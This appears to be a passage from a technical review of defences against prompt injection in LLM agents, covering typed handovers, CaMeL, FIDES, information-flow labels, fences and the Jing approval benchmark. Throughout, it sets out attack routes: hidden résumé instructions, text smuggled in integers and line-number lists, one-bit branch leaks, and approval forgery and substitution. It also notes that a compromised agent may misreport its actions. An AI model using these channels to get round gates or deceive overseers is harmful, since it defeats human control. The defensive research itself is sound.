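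Beurer-Kellner and colleagues defend the remaining risk much as Bernstein does, arguing that whoever wrote the hostile file could have got the same result by sending a genuine-looking invoice. This argument is weaker when people also look at the documents. In another of their examples, a separate model reads each job applicant's résumé and reports facts such as years of experience. An applicant could lie on the résumé, but a recruiter could see the lie and question it. An instruction in white text on a white page could make the model report twenty years of experience while the recruiter sees three. A supplier could likewise send an invoice that shows €1,000 to an employee but makes the reader report €100,000.

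### Letting numbers and choices through

A planner that never sees content can't make decisions that depend on it. If VAR1 is a supplier's email, the planner can have it summarised or show it to an employee, but it can't choose different steps depending on whether the supplier wants payment or has a complaint. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to fix bugs but may not read the bug reports, so it can't determine what to fix.

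Willison had already made one exception. If the reader only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, code can check that its answer is one of them and pass it to the planner. Jacob and colleagues turn this exception into a general method, which they call type-directed privilege separation. The reader may send the planner four types of data:

- integers
- floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part
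- true/false values
- choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance

A handover can have several fields, as long as each has one of these types. Free text stays in a variable that the planner can't read. The planner often needs very little information anyway. *Twin Agent* (2026) observes that only a small part of a long untrusted document may matter for the planner's next decision.

Jacob and colleagues place no restriction on data passing from the planner to the reader, because the reader can't act. This is safe only if the reader's text never leaves the system. Suppose the planner gives the reader some ledger entries to help it interpret an email, and code later copies the reader's draft into a reply. A compromised reader can then put the ledger entries into the draft. The planner should therefore not give the reader private data, even though the reader has no tools.

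### Three case studies

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each in a conventional version and a version with restricted types. They used GPT-4o for the shopping and scheduling agents and Claude Sonnet 4 for the bug-fixing agent.

| Task | What the planner receives | Attack success rate | Task completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Review scores and the number of reviews | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
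| Scheduling a meeting | A list of time slots | 63% → 0% | 90% → 91% |
| Fixing a bug | A file number and line numbers | 94.3% → 0% | 49.7% → 14.6% |

The shopping agent looks for a requested product in a simulated shop with about 1.2 million items. The attacker poses as a customer and adds a warning to one review, claiming that the product is a federally banned substance, so that the agent will buy something else. In the protected version, the reading agent gives each review two integers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planner uses the median of each score, which a single hostile review usually barely moves. But if a product has only three reviews, an attacker who writes two of them controls the median.

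The two shopping agents each completed only about 22% of 500 tasks, and their totals differed by three tasks. The restriction evidently did little harm here, but agents that fail this often aren't a demanding test of what the planner needs to know.

The scheduling agent arranges a meeting by email with someone who may be trying to steal the user's calendar. The researchers put a secret code in every calendar entry and counted an attack as successful if any outgoing email contained it. In the protected version, the reader converts the other person's emails into a list of one-hour slots, and the planner compares those slots with the calendar without ever reading the emails. If the emails include a topic or a video link, a program copies it into the new calendar entry without showing it to the planner. The other person can still learn when the user is free by proposing one slot after another.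 Any useful scheduler reveals some of this information, and the test didn't count it.

Time slots give a scheduler nearly everything it needs, but a file number and some line numbers leave out most of a bug report. In the bug-fixing study, the reader studies the report and a read-only copy of the code, then tells the planner where the bug is, and the planner has to work out what is wrong there. The completion rate fell by 35 points, to less than a third of its former level, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the missing description. The comparison may somewhat exaggerate the effect of this restriction, because the researchers tested the conventional agent without an attack but the protected one with injections in the reports, some of which may have led the reader to send the wrong location. Adding a field for the bug type, chosen from a fixed list, might recover some of the lost performance,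 but the tested handover had no such field.

The zeros in the table also need careful reading, because the researchers counted the bug-fixing attack as successful only if the agent obeyed its instruction to create a file called pipipi.py. An attacker who knew the design would instead target the numbers that the reader passes to the planner. A false bug report could make the reader point to the line that checks passwords, and the planner, expecting a bug there, might change a correct check.

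A number can also lead the planner to hostile text if it points to a record that contains some. The planner uses the file number to open a file, and in a public project that file may contain a stranger's comment. The accounts-payable planner has the same problem with an order number if the order includes a description that a supplier wrote. Its database query should therefore return amounts and dates but no free text.

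### Hiding text in integers

Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer cannot contain an injected command, because a command needs some free text. This is true of a small integer such as a score from 1 to 5, but not of integers in general. Computers already store text as numbers. In the common ASCII code, the letters of "PAY" are 80, 65 and 89. Written one after another as three bytes, they form a single integer:

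$$80 \times 256^2 + 65 \times 256 + 89 = 5{,}259{,}609$$

A sentence of 50 characters can be encoded as an integer of about 120 digits. The researchers' checking code is written in Python, which sets no fixed limit on the size of an integer, so a check that accepts any integer would accept the encoded sentence.

The planner would still have to decode the number and obey it. A planner that expects a price may well do neither, and the study tested no attack of this kind. But type-directed separation is supposed to make the planner's behaviour irrelevant, and if integers can be any size, that behaviour could matter again.

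A list of small numbers is a more plausible hiding place, since a model could recognise 80, 65, 89 as letters without doing any arithmetic. The bug-fixing handover contains a list of line numbers with no stated limit on its length. Checking that each line exists wouldn't help much, because any file with at least 122 lines has a line number for every English letter. Sorting the numbers and removing repeats would scramble a message spelled this way. If the sorted list were also limited to ten lines from a 1,000-line file, it could carry at most about 78 bits, or roughly ten characters.

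Each type therefore needs a range as well as a name. A score might run from 1 to 5 and an amount from 1 cent to €100,000. Fixed choices are safe only if the developer wrote them. If code builds the list from product names or file names, strangers may have written some of the choices.

Even a short text field leaves room for an instruction. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a reader convert untrusted documentation into a strict description of a program's functions, with names of, for example, at most 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive sufficiently strict formatting. Yet "ignore_tests_and_push_to_main" is a valid function name with 29 characters. A planner might well ignore the instruction in it, but security would then again depend on the planner.

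### Free-text summaries

Many designers want the reader to send a summary because it gives the planner the context that the bug-fixing agent lacked. ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes both approaches in one commercial system. The company sells software that manages employees' access to computer systems, and some of its agents approve or deny access requests. Quarantined agents read the reasons employees give and usually convert each one into one of a fixed set of options. When the decision needs more detail, they write a summary with anything resembling a command removed.

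ConductorOne argues that even a fully compromised quarantined agent can't carry the attack further, because the tool for approving access doesn't exist in its environment. That holds for the fixed choices but not for the summaries, because the attacker may control the agent that is supposed to remove the commands. That agent could write that the employee's manager approved the request on Tuesday, which isn't a command, or copy the injection word for word. Willison warns about this kind of chain, in which one model's output becomes another's input, and would treat everything downstream of untrusted text as untrusted.

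Summarising stops some attacks. An injection succeeds only if the first model reproduces it in a form that also works on the second, and many clumsy ones will fail. But the attacker can revise the email and send it again, so the system still has to contain the damage after one attempt succeeds.

### The size of a handover

The difference between a typed handover and a summary is easy to calculate. Suppose the accounts-payable reader sends the planner three fields for each email.

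| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier number | 400 | 8.6 |
| Amount in cents, up to €100,000 | 10,000,000 | 23.3 |
| Document type | 4 | 2.0 |
| Whole handover | 16 billion | about 34 |

A field with $n$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, and the limits for separate fields add up. The four document types could be an invoice, a query, a notice of changed bank details and anything else.

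Now suppose that the reader sends a summary of 200 tokens instead, and that its model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The limit is

$$200 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 3{,}300 \text{ bits,}$$

or nearly 100 times as much. Sensible English carries far less than this, since most sequences of tokens are gibberish. But 200 tokens are ample for a detailed instruction with a false justification.

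The 34-bit limit applies to each email, so an attacker who sends 100 emails can pass on 3,400 bits, slightly more than one summary can carry. If the planner keeps all the handovers in one context, it might in principle find a message spread across them. Starting a new planner session for each email prevents this.

The company can shrink the handover further by using code to fill in whatever code can find out. If the mail system can verify which supplier's account sent an email, code can fill in the supplier number. The reader then supplies only the amount and the document type, about 25 bits. This also follows Bernstein's advice about separate sources, because an email from one supplier can no longer produce an invoice in another's name. The check doesn't help if the attacker has broken into the supplier's mailbox.

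### False values in valid fields

A narrow handover keeps the reader from passing on new instructions, but it can still pass on false values. With only 34 bits, a compromised reader can request a false payment of €100,000 by sending supplier 217, an amount of 10,000,000 cents and the document type "invoice". Every field is within its range, and there is no instruction for a filter to find. If supplier 217 is the attacker and the planner pays whatever the reader reports, the attacker gets the money.

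Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their example is an agent that trades shares based on social media, which an attacker could mislead by posting many negative comments about a company. They treat such deception as arguably distinct from prompt injection. That distinction is reasonable for research on prompt injection, but it makes no difference to the owner of the bank account, who loses the same money whether a false amount came from an injected instruction or from a lie that the reading agent passed on.

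Conventional accounting has the same weakness. A payment clerk working from a form with boxes for the supplier and the amount can't tell whether the goods arrived. But the clerk can ask to see the original letter and may notice that it is oddly written or suspiciously urgent. The planner doesn't see those clues. A true/false field for "looks suspicious" would help against ordinary fraud, but a compromised reader would set it to false.

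The company therefore needs to limit the loss from false values as well. Let $H$ be the set of handovers that the checking code accepts, and $L(h)$ the greatest loss that can follow from handover $h$. A compromised reader can choose any member of $H$, so one handover can cost at most

$$L_{\max} = \max_{h \in H} L(h).$$

$L(h)$ has to include the worst action that the planner could take and the gate would allow, even if the planner normally behaves sensibly. A language-model planner may mishandle some unusual combination of values, and an attacker can keep looking for such a combination.

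With a free-text summary, $H$ contains up to $10^{1000}$ messages, and the loss $L(h)$ depends on how the planner responds to persuasion. Nobody can check the planner's response to each message, so the only safe estimate is the largest loss that the planner's authority and the gate permit. The typed handover allows 16 billion messages, but the company doesn't have to check each one. If it pays every reported invoice without further checks, the loss depends only on the amount, which is at most €100,000.

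Limiting the reading agent to fewer bits does not necessarily reduce the possible loss. A true/false field that means "pay this invoice" carries one bit and can release the full €100,000. If the agent can report one false invoice for each of the 400 suppliers, the possible loss is again €40 million.

The gate that matches payments to orders reduces this to the earlier figure of €2 million in genuine bills paid early, provided that neither the reading agent nor the suppliers can alter the order records.

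## Fixing the plan before untrusted content is read

A narrow handover limits what a compromised reader can pass to the planner. The planner can also complete its plan before the reader opens anything, so the reader's reports can't change the plan. In this pattern, called plan-then-execute, the planner receives only the user's request and writes out every tool call in advance. Ordinary code then makes the calls.

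For example, an employee in accounts payable asks the system to pay the invoice that supplier 217 emailed this morning and to confirm the payment. The planner might write this:

```
email   = latest_email(supplier=217)
invoice = ask_reader(email, "order number and amount")
pay(supplier=217, order=invoice.order, amount=invoice.amount)
send_email(supplier=217, text="We have paid " + invoice.amount)
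```

Designers call the pattern code-then-execute when the plan is a program with named values, like this one, rather than a list of steps. If the email contains a hidden instruction to send the ledger to a stranger, the reader may follow it, but it has no tools, and no line of the program sends the ledger. The planner can't add such a line because it has already finished.

Database programmers use a similar technique against SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. The programmer writes the command first, with placeholders for the form's contents, which the database then treats only as data. If a customer enters a deletion command as a surname, the database stores it as text and doesn't run it.

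The customer can still enter a false surname under this technique, and a fixed plan has the same limitation. A compromised reader can't add a second payment, but it can report a €1,000 invoice as €100,000, and the third line of the program will pay that amount.

### Tasks that a fixed plan can complete

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data turn out to be. Let $D$ be the set of possible states of the mailbox and other stores, and $S(d)$ the set of action sequences that complete the task in state $d$. The task is data-independent if

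$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing.$$

Forwarding the latest three emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the plan can refer to the emails without opening them. Sending the colleague a summary is also data-independent if a reader without tools writes it. A hostile email can make the summary wrong or empty, but it can't change the recipient. Creating a calendar entry only if one of the emails contains a meeting request is data-dependent, because the steps depend on what the emails say.

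Companies plan some of their work so that it doesn't depend on data that arrives later. A purchase order fixes the supplier, the goods and the price before the invoice arrives, so the invoice can't add anything to the order. But suppliers also send complaints, corrections and queries, and somebody has to read those before deciding what to do.

The proportion of such work varies a lot. AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under prompt injection, has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of its office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which resembles accounts payable work.

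### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, adds protection for the values that pass through a fixed plan. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes it as a combination of the Dual LLM pattern with older techniques for tracking information through a program. CaMeL works as follows:

1. The planner sees the user's request and writes a program in a language close to Python.
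2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model without tools. That model returns a value in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter keeps a label on every value. The label records where the value came from and who may receive it, and anything computed from the value inherits these restrictions.
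5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the labels and allows or refuses the call.

In the payment example, the amount would carry a label showing that it came from supplier 217's email. The payment tool's policy could block any amount with that label or require an employee to confirm it. The policy for outgoing email could block a value from being sent to anyone not named in its label. A compromised reader can still report a false amount, but it can't remove the label.

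The labels have no effect unless someone writes these policies. If a company installs CaMeL but allows every call to its payment tool, CaMeL protects the plan's steps, but untrusted content can still change the amounts paid.

A CaMeL program can contain branches, as long as the planner writes all of them before the first tool call. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo average 52 lines, 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. About 79% of the branches depend only on values internal to the plan, so the planner can list the possible cases without seeing outside data.

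*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which adapts the approach to systems of several agents, compares CaMeL's record on AgentDojo with three simpler defences. One removes tools the task doesn't need, another marks untrusted text, and the third repeats the user's request after that text. CaMeL is substantially more secure than all three but completes fewer tasks, a reduction the paper calls comparatively modest. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the loss for defences of this kind at up to 30% of the completion rate, which most accounts departments would consider large.

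### FIDES

In Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, the planner works throughout the task, choosing one tool call at a time as in a conventional agent. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the planner has already received, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. CaMeL needs labels only on the values in its program, because its planner never receives a tool's results. FIDES also labels the planner's conversation, because it determines the next call.

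Each label has two parts. One is an integrity level $I$, with 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted. The other is the set $R$ of people who may read the data. If a value draws on two sources, FIDES combines their labels:

$$(I_1, R_1) \sqcup (I_2, R_2) = (\min(I_1, I_2),\; R_1 \cap R_2).$$

The integrity half is Biba's low-water-mark rule. The confidentiality half limits readers to those allowed to read both sources. If accounts staff and supplier 217 may read one ledger entry, and accounts staff and supplier 305 may read another, only accounts staff may read a sentence based on both.

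Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- **Trusted action.** A tool call with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to make it and its arguments rest on trusted data.
- **Permitted flow.** A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

An injection can still trigger a message under the permitted-flow policy, but the policy limits the damage because the message can contain only data that its recipients were already allowed to read.

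The planner can open a variable, but its conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the trusted-action policy blocks further consequential calls. To avoid this, the planner can have a quarantined model answer a question about the text with true or false, or with a choice from a fixed list. FIDES records the type of the answer in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted true/false value where it would refuse untrusted prose. In the meeting example, the planner opens only the answer to "is there a meeting request?" If the answer is true, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date and participants, then passes them to the calendar tool without seeing them.

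The guarantee covers only direct flows of data. An attacker who can watch which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the private data that influenced the choice. Preventing this entirely would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything private. Costa and colleagues accept the weaker guarantee. Web browsers have the same limitation, as does TaintDroid, a research system that tracks private data on Android phones.

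### How FIDES performed

The main AgentDojo experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and an attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has. The completion rates below were measured without an attack and averaged over the four environments.

| Agent | Successful attacks without policies | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 152 | 84% | 42% |
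| Planner never opens a variable | 0 | 47% | 46% |
| FIDES | 21 | 61% | 50% |

With policies switched on, no attack succeeded against any of the three. Without them, 21 succeeded against FIDES, because its planner could open hidden hostile text and then follow the instructions in it. Removing unneeded tools at the start of each task left 20 successful attacks, since an injection can misuse the tools that remain.

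Costa and colleagues stress that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than the conventional agent when both must obey the policies. An owner deciding whether to add protection would instead compare FIDES with the unprotected agent, and it completes 34 points fewer tasks than that agent. The loss depends partly on the model. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. OpenAI's o1 did better, raising FIDES's lead over the conventional agent under the policies to 16 points. Newer models probably handle variables better still, but no model will complete a task that requires obeying an untrusted file, because the trusted-action policy is designed to prevent that.

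The absence of successful attacks is stronger evidence that the agent's steps were protected than that the values used in them were. The policies in the experiment didn't check whether a call's arguments were trusted, so they would have allowed a planned payment with a false amount. The count also excluded attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's steps or leaking anything. That is a defensible way to measure hijacking, but a company that pays invoices would count an altered amount as an attack.

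The labels were also unusually accurate, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that at least one attack in the benchmark targeted. A company has no such list and has to label each field according to who could have written it. If it wrongly marks a single field as trusted, an injection can reach the planner.

Correct labels don't guarantee sensible decisions either. In one task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It never opened the transaction descriptions, which were untrusted. It decided that one transaction was suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without violating any policy.

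### Fewer requests for approval

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like the one above treat the protected agent unfairly. In practice, an unprotected agent often asks a person before it does anything with consequences. The benchmark lets it act without asking, while the protected agent fails a task whenever a policy blocks it. The researchers propose measuring TCR@k, the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions, so TCR@0 is the share it completes alone.

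PRUDENTIA extends FIDES by giving the planner knowledge of the policies. The tool descriptions state which policy applies, and the planner can see the label of its own conversation. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. Without human help, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES. It also reduced the total number of human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9.

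PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a text, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But a user who overlooks a hidden instruction in the text has also approved whatever the agent does because of it. The experiments counted interventions on harmless tasks and assumed that the user would agree, so they didn't measure how often people would notice an injection before endorsing the text.

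### Agents that operate a screen

Fixed plans seem least suited to agents that use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't know in advance where a button will be or whether a pop-up will cover it. Labels and policies are also less useful for these agents, because a call to a payment tool is identifiable as a payment, but a click at a pair of coordinates might log the user in or delete a file.

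Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting by having the planner write branches for everything the screen might plausibly show. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen. A second quarantined call compares the description with a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns true or false. The interpreter then takes the matching branch. The average plan has 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of its steps are fallbacks that don't run in a given attempt.

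The design was tested on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the tasks that the benchmark can grade automatically. With protection, it solved 31 of those 109 at the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The paper's claim that the design retains up to 57% of performance uses the five-attempt figure, which assumes that something can pick out the successful attempt. In a comparison of nine planning models on 17 tasks, GPT-5 did best, solving 12. The choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of the model that reads the screen, so planners released since then may well close part of the gap between protected and unprotected performance.

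A single plan also uses far fewer tokens. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, while a version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it resends the whole history to the planner at every step.

Both versions leave out policies on data, so they protect only the list of possible actions. The quarantined models' answers still decide which branch runs, so false answers can steer the agent into a branch that suits the attacker.

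### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

Benchmarks can show that particular attacks fail, but not that all attacks will. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* uses proofs instead, which the program Isabelle checks. It considers 25 small agents, each following a plan that a trusted planner fixed in advance.

The analysis compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same gate, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. Let $L$ be the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by sending text to an agent and watching what comes out. The agent is relatively secure if

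$$L(\text{agent}) \subseteq L(\text{reference}).$$

For example, suppose a user has authorised an agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails the agent "send your calendar", and the agent obeys. This counts as secure, because the attacker could have got the calendar from the reference agent by requesting a meeting. If the email also makes the agent include a password-reset code, the agent is insecure, because the reference agent never sends the code to anyone.

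Unlike with ordinary policies, nobody has to list what each task may disclose, because the task itself sets the standard. But that standard can be too generous. If the reference agent tells callers whether they have guessed a PIN correctly, an attacker can tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them, so an injection that reveals the whole PIN at once counts as secure. The analysis defines a stricter version that rejects this case, and its result about fences holds under that version too.

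### Early, middle and late fences

A fence is a rule in the gate that withdraws tools when untrusted content arrives. The fence theorem states that any plan is relatively secure if the gate revokes every tool that an injection could call at the first untrusted read, and never gives those tools back. It holds for every text an attacker might send, under these conditions:

- Each injection causes a single tool call.
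- The moments at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance. They don't depend on a secret or on the gate's responses.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that reach it, but not their timing or any refused calls.

The theorem also assumes that every run ends. To cover agents that run indefinitely, it needs the further assumption that the model eventually stops obeying injections.

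The position of the fence matters, for example in a plan that reads an email and a secret. "Lock" here means that the gate withdraws the sending tool.

| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected call can send |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Lock, email, secret | Nothing |
| Middle | Email, lock, secret | Private data already in memory |
| Late | Email, secret, lock | That data and the secret |

An injection in an email can add a tool call that wasn't in the plan, and the model can make that call at any time after reading the email. Tool calls therefore have to be restricted before the model reads the email. Restricting them just before the model accesses the secret, or just before the planned use of the sending tool, isn't enough. OpenSSH follows the same order when it gives network traffic to a process that starts without special privileges.

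The analysis also models the GitHub leak. Withdrawing the agent's tool for opening pull requests once it read the first issue would have prevented the leak, whatever the issue contained. It would also have prevented the agent from opening a legitimate pull request to fix the reported bug. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent is under the same restriction. A gate that refuses everything is perfectly secure by this definition, so designers have to measure completed tasks separately.

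An agent that handles one email after another eventually needs its tools back. If the gate restores them while the previous email is still in the context, an injection in that email can make the agent misuse them. The gate can safely restore them at the start of a new session that retains nothing from the email.

The condition about single calls leaves out an attack that needs no extra call. In one of the analysed agents, the plan reads a secret and an email, then sends the email's text back to its sender. The injection overwrites the stored email text with the secret, so the plan's own call sends the secret instead. The fence has to allow that call because the plan needs it. Running the injected steps in a sandbox and discarding whatever they write prevents the leak.

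### Dual LLM agents with and without labels

The analysis also covers what an injection can leak from a Dual LLM agent by corrupting the quarantined model's answers. In its example, the plan is to read a user's private notes and an attacker's email, have the quarantined model draft a reply from both, and send the reply to the attacker.

Without labels, this agent leaks the notes. The injection makes the quarantined model quote them in its draft, which the agent then sends as planned.

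With labels like CaMeL's, the notes are private, and so is every answer based on them. The gate stops private values from being sent to the attacker, so the agent is secure whatever the quarantined model does. But the gate also blocks the honest reply, so the user's correspondents never get an answer.

The agent leaks again if the attacker can see the contents of refused requests, for instance in an error message or a public log, because a refused reply can still quote the notes. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless here, because the plan calls for a reply in every case.

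Labels on values also miss information that passes through a branch. In another version, the plan emails the attacker the number 1 if the quarantined model answers yes and 0 if it answers no. Both numbers are constants that the planner wrote, so their labels are public and the gate lets them through. An injection can make the answer depend on the notes, so that each email gives the attacker one bit about them. In principle, 27 such emails could extract an eight-digit balance.

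CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this channel by also labelling values according to the conditions that led to them. The analysis models only the normal mode, so it doesn't show whether strict mode closes the channel.

All these verdicts concern only information leaks to an attacker. They don't cover injected payments that reveal nothing, multi-agent systems or mistakes by the planner. The proofs also assume that every tool call goes through the gate and that attackers can't write to the sources the plan trusts. A shared calendar violates the second assumption if strangers can add invitations to it.

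### Labels and policies for a supplier payment

Splitting the agents and fixing the plan protects the choice of steps, while protecting the values takes labels and policies as well. In the accounts-payable example, the plan guarantees that one request from an employee leads to at most one payment, to supplier 217, and one confirmation. The values in those calls need labels such as these:

| Value | Who could have written it | Who may read it |
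|---|---|---|
| Supplier number in the request | Employee | Staff, supplier 217 |
| Order number and amount in the email | Supplier 217 or an impostor | Staff, supplier 217 |
| Account number on file | Employee who verified it | Staff, supplier 217 |
| Amount due in the ledger | Staff | Staff, supplier 217 |
| Other suppliers' prices | Staff | Staff |

The policy for outgoing email can allow a message to supplier 217 only if that supplier is permitted to read every value in it, which keeps other suppliers' prices out of the confirmation.

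The same strictness would stop the payment tool from paying any emailed invoice, as Biba's strict rule did. The company can instead take the account number and amount from its own records, so the email supplies only an order number. A certified transaction of the kind Clark and Wilson proposed then accepts that number only if it matches a delivered, unpaid order from supplier 217.

If the largest such order is worth €12,000, a compromised reader can cause at most one early payment of €12,000 per request. This protection depends on an employee making each request. If every incoming email starts a new run of the plan, an attacker can get all of supplier 217's open orders paid early by sending one email per order.

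## Checking and carrying out writes

A fixed plan limits which actions an agent can request, but the system must still decide whether to allow each request and carry out those it allows. If the planner holds the password to the payment system, it can bypass that check. Banks use a procedure called maker-checker, in which one person requests a transaction and another approves it, and an agent system can handle each write in much the same way.

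| Step | Agent system | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | An agent fills in a record with fixed fields | A clerk, the maker, fills in a payment form |
| Decision | A gate allows the action, refuses it or sends it for approval | Software checks the form and the maker's limit |
| Approval | A second party approves the exact action | A second clerk, the checker, approves the form |
| Execution | A component with the credential acts | The payment system sends the money |
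| Record | The gate and the executing component write a log | The system logs what both clerks did |

### From proposal to record

The fixed format keeps the gate simple. A request to pay order 8841 contains only an action and a number, and code can check both. A shell command is much harder to judge because the same file can have several names and there are many ways to write the same deletion.

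The gate's decision closely resembles the checks in banking software, but an agent can submit requests far faster than a clerk. A limit of €100,000 per payment gives little protection if an agent can make 400 payments in a minute, so the gate also has to track totals. It should also refuse requests when something goes wrong, such as when it can't read its policy file.

A bank's checker has a separate login and reasons of their own to refuse. An agent system needs an approver whose answer the requesting agent can't supply, which rules out an "approved" field that the planner fills in. (Agents that approve one another's requests can undo the separation altogether.)

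In a bank, neither clerk can send money except through the payment system. Similarly, in an agent system, only the executing component holds the credential, such as a password or access key. That component has no decisions left to make, so it can be ordinary code without a model. The gate and the executing component should also write the log, because a compromised agent may give a false account of what it did.

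### Approving an exact action once

An approval can go wrong even if the person giving it makes no mistake. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* analyses two agents that may send an email only with the approval of their user, Alice. An approval lets an agent reply after reading untrusted content, whereas a fence on the sending tool would block that reply.

In the first case, Alice's approval covers the sending tool. The agent reads an email containing an instruction to send private data from the agent's memory. Alice approves a reply, and the gate will now allow the next message, whatever it contains. If the model follows the injected instruction after this approval but before the plan sends the reply, the private data goes to the attacker. The injected message also uses up the approval, so the gate refuses Alice's real reply. A log that recorded only the tool's name would show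 one approval and one message, just as it would if Alice's reply had been sent.

In the second case, Alice approves the exact text of her reply. The gate now blocks the injected message unless the private data is identical to that text. If it is identical, the injected call sends the reply one step early and the gate blocks the planned call. An attacker who sees only the messages and their order learns nothing, but one who can also time the steps sees that the reply arrived early and learns that the private data is identical to it.

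That leak reveals a single yes-or-no fact, which is much better than losing the data itself. It could matter if the attacker can influence what Alice writes, because they could then test one guess after another. Holding approved messages until a fixed time should hide the difference.

Approval of an exact action has to cover everything the action depends on. *L3M* applies this to build recipes, the instructions for turning source code into a program. When a person approves a recipe, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. The hash covers the recipe, the files it directly includes and the scripts it runs. If any of these are edited, the system won't run the recipe until a person approves it again. An approved run takes no arguments from the model, so the agent can't add anything at the last moment.

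If an employee approves "pay invoice 5512" and someone then changes the supplier's account on file, the money goes to the new account under the old approval. The approval should therefore list the supplier, account, amount and invoice, and the executing component should compare all four with the records just before it pays.

Single use is hard to enforce because paying and recording the payment are separate operations. If the component pays first and crashes before it marks the approval as used, it may pay again after restarting. If it marks the approval first and then crashes, the supplier may get nothing. *L3M* has the same difficulty with actions outside its own system, and leaves the outside service to reconcile the call or make a repeat harmless. For payments, the component can prevent a double payment by sending the approval's unique number with the instruction, provided the bank refuses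 a second payment with the same number.

### The Jing benchmark

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Qishuai Jing, measures a complete write path. Jing built a four-role system for an agent that runs commands and changes files on a Windows computer. A planner drafts actions, a gate checks them against 17 rules, an executor carries out the permitted ones, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. Jing assumes that an attacker controls everything the agent proposes. The tests start from a proposed action, so they don't measure how easily hostile text could deceive the model.

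The benchmark has 313 cases in five groups:

- 54 ordinary tasks that the system should allow
- 74 openly dangerous operations
- 122 bypass attempts, which express a forbidden operation in a form that the gate may not recognise
- 31 attacks on approvals, such as changing a file after its approval, forging an approval or using one twice
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file or a log that the system can't write to

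Jing finalized the cases before testing eight versions of the system. The results for five of those versions show most of what happened. The attack figures cover 117 bypass attempts and exclude five others that could not have run on any system.

| Version | Successful bypass attempts | Ordinary tasks refused | Attacks on approvals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% | No approvals |
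| Gate that checks command text | 43.6% | 0% | 2 of 27 |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% | 61.3% |
| The same, with a check of file contents | 30.8% | 0% | 90.3% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% | 90.3% |

Checking file contents has no effect on bypass attempts, but it blocks nine more of the 31 attacks on approvals. Jing's first version verified the description of the approved action but not the file it would run, so an agent could get a harmless file approved, replace its contents and have the executor run the replacement. In a live test of seven such substitutions, two deleted a decoy file. With this check added, none of the seven ran. An earlier version also accepted some used approvals, blocking 77.8% of attempts to reuse one. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%.

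The largest late improvement came from the sandbox, a set of operating-system restrictions on which files a program can change. It reduced successful bypass attempts from 36 to nine. The gate checks a description of an action, which an attacker can disguise. The sandbox acts when the program tries to change a file, after the operating system has identified it. Without the sandbox, the four roles still let through almost a third of the bypass attempts, so a company that copied only the division of roles would get much less protection than the headline figure indicates.

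A company that pays invoices could add a similar barrier by having its bank refuse payments to accounts that aren't on an approved list. A mistake in the company's own gate would then be less likely to send money to a stranger.

The sandbox also caused all the refusals of ordinary tasks. The gate allowed work in the agent's project folder and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed changes only in the current session's folder. As a result, the sandbox blocked six of the 54 ordinary tasks after they had passed the gate. Allowing the same folders in both would probably recover some of those tasks.

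### How far to trust the 7.7%

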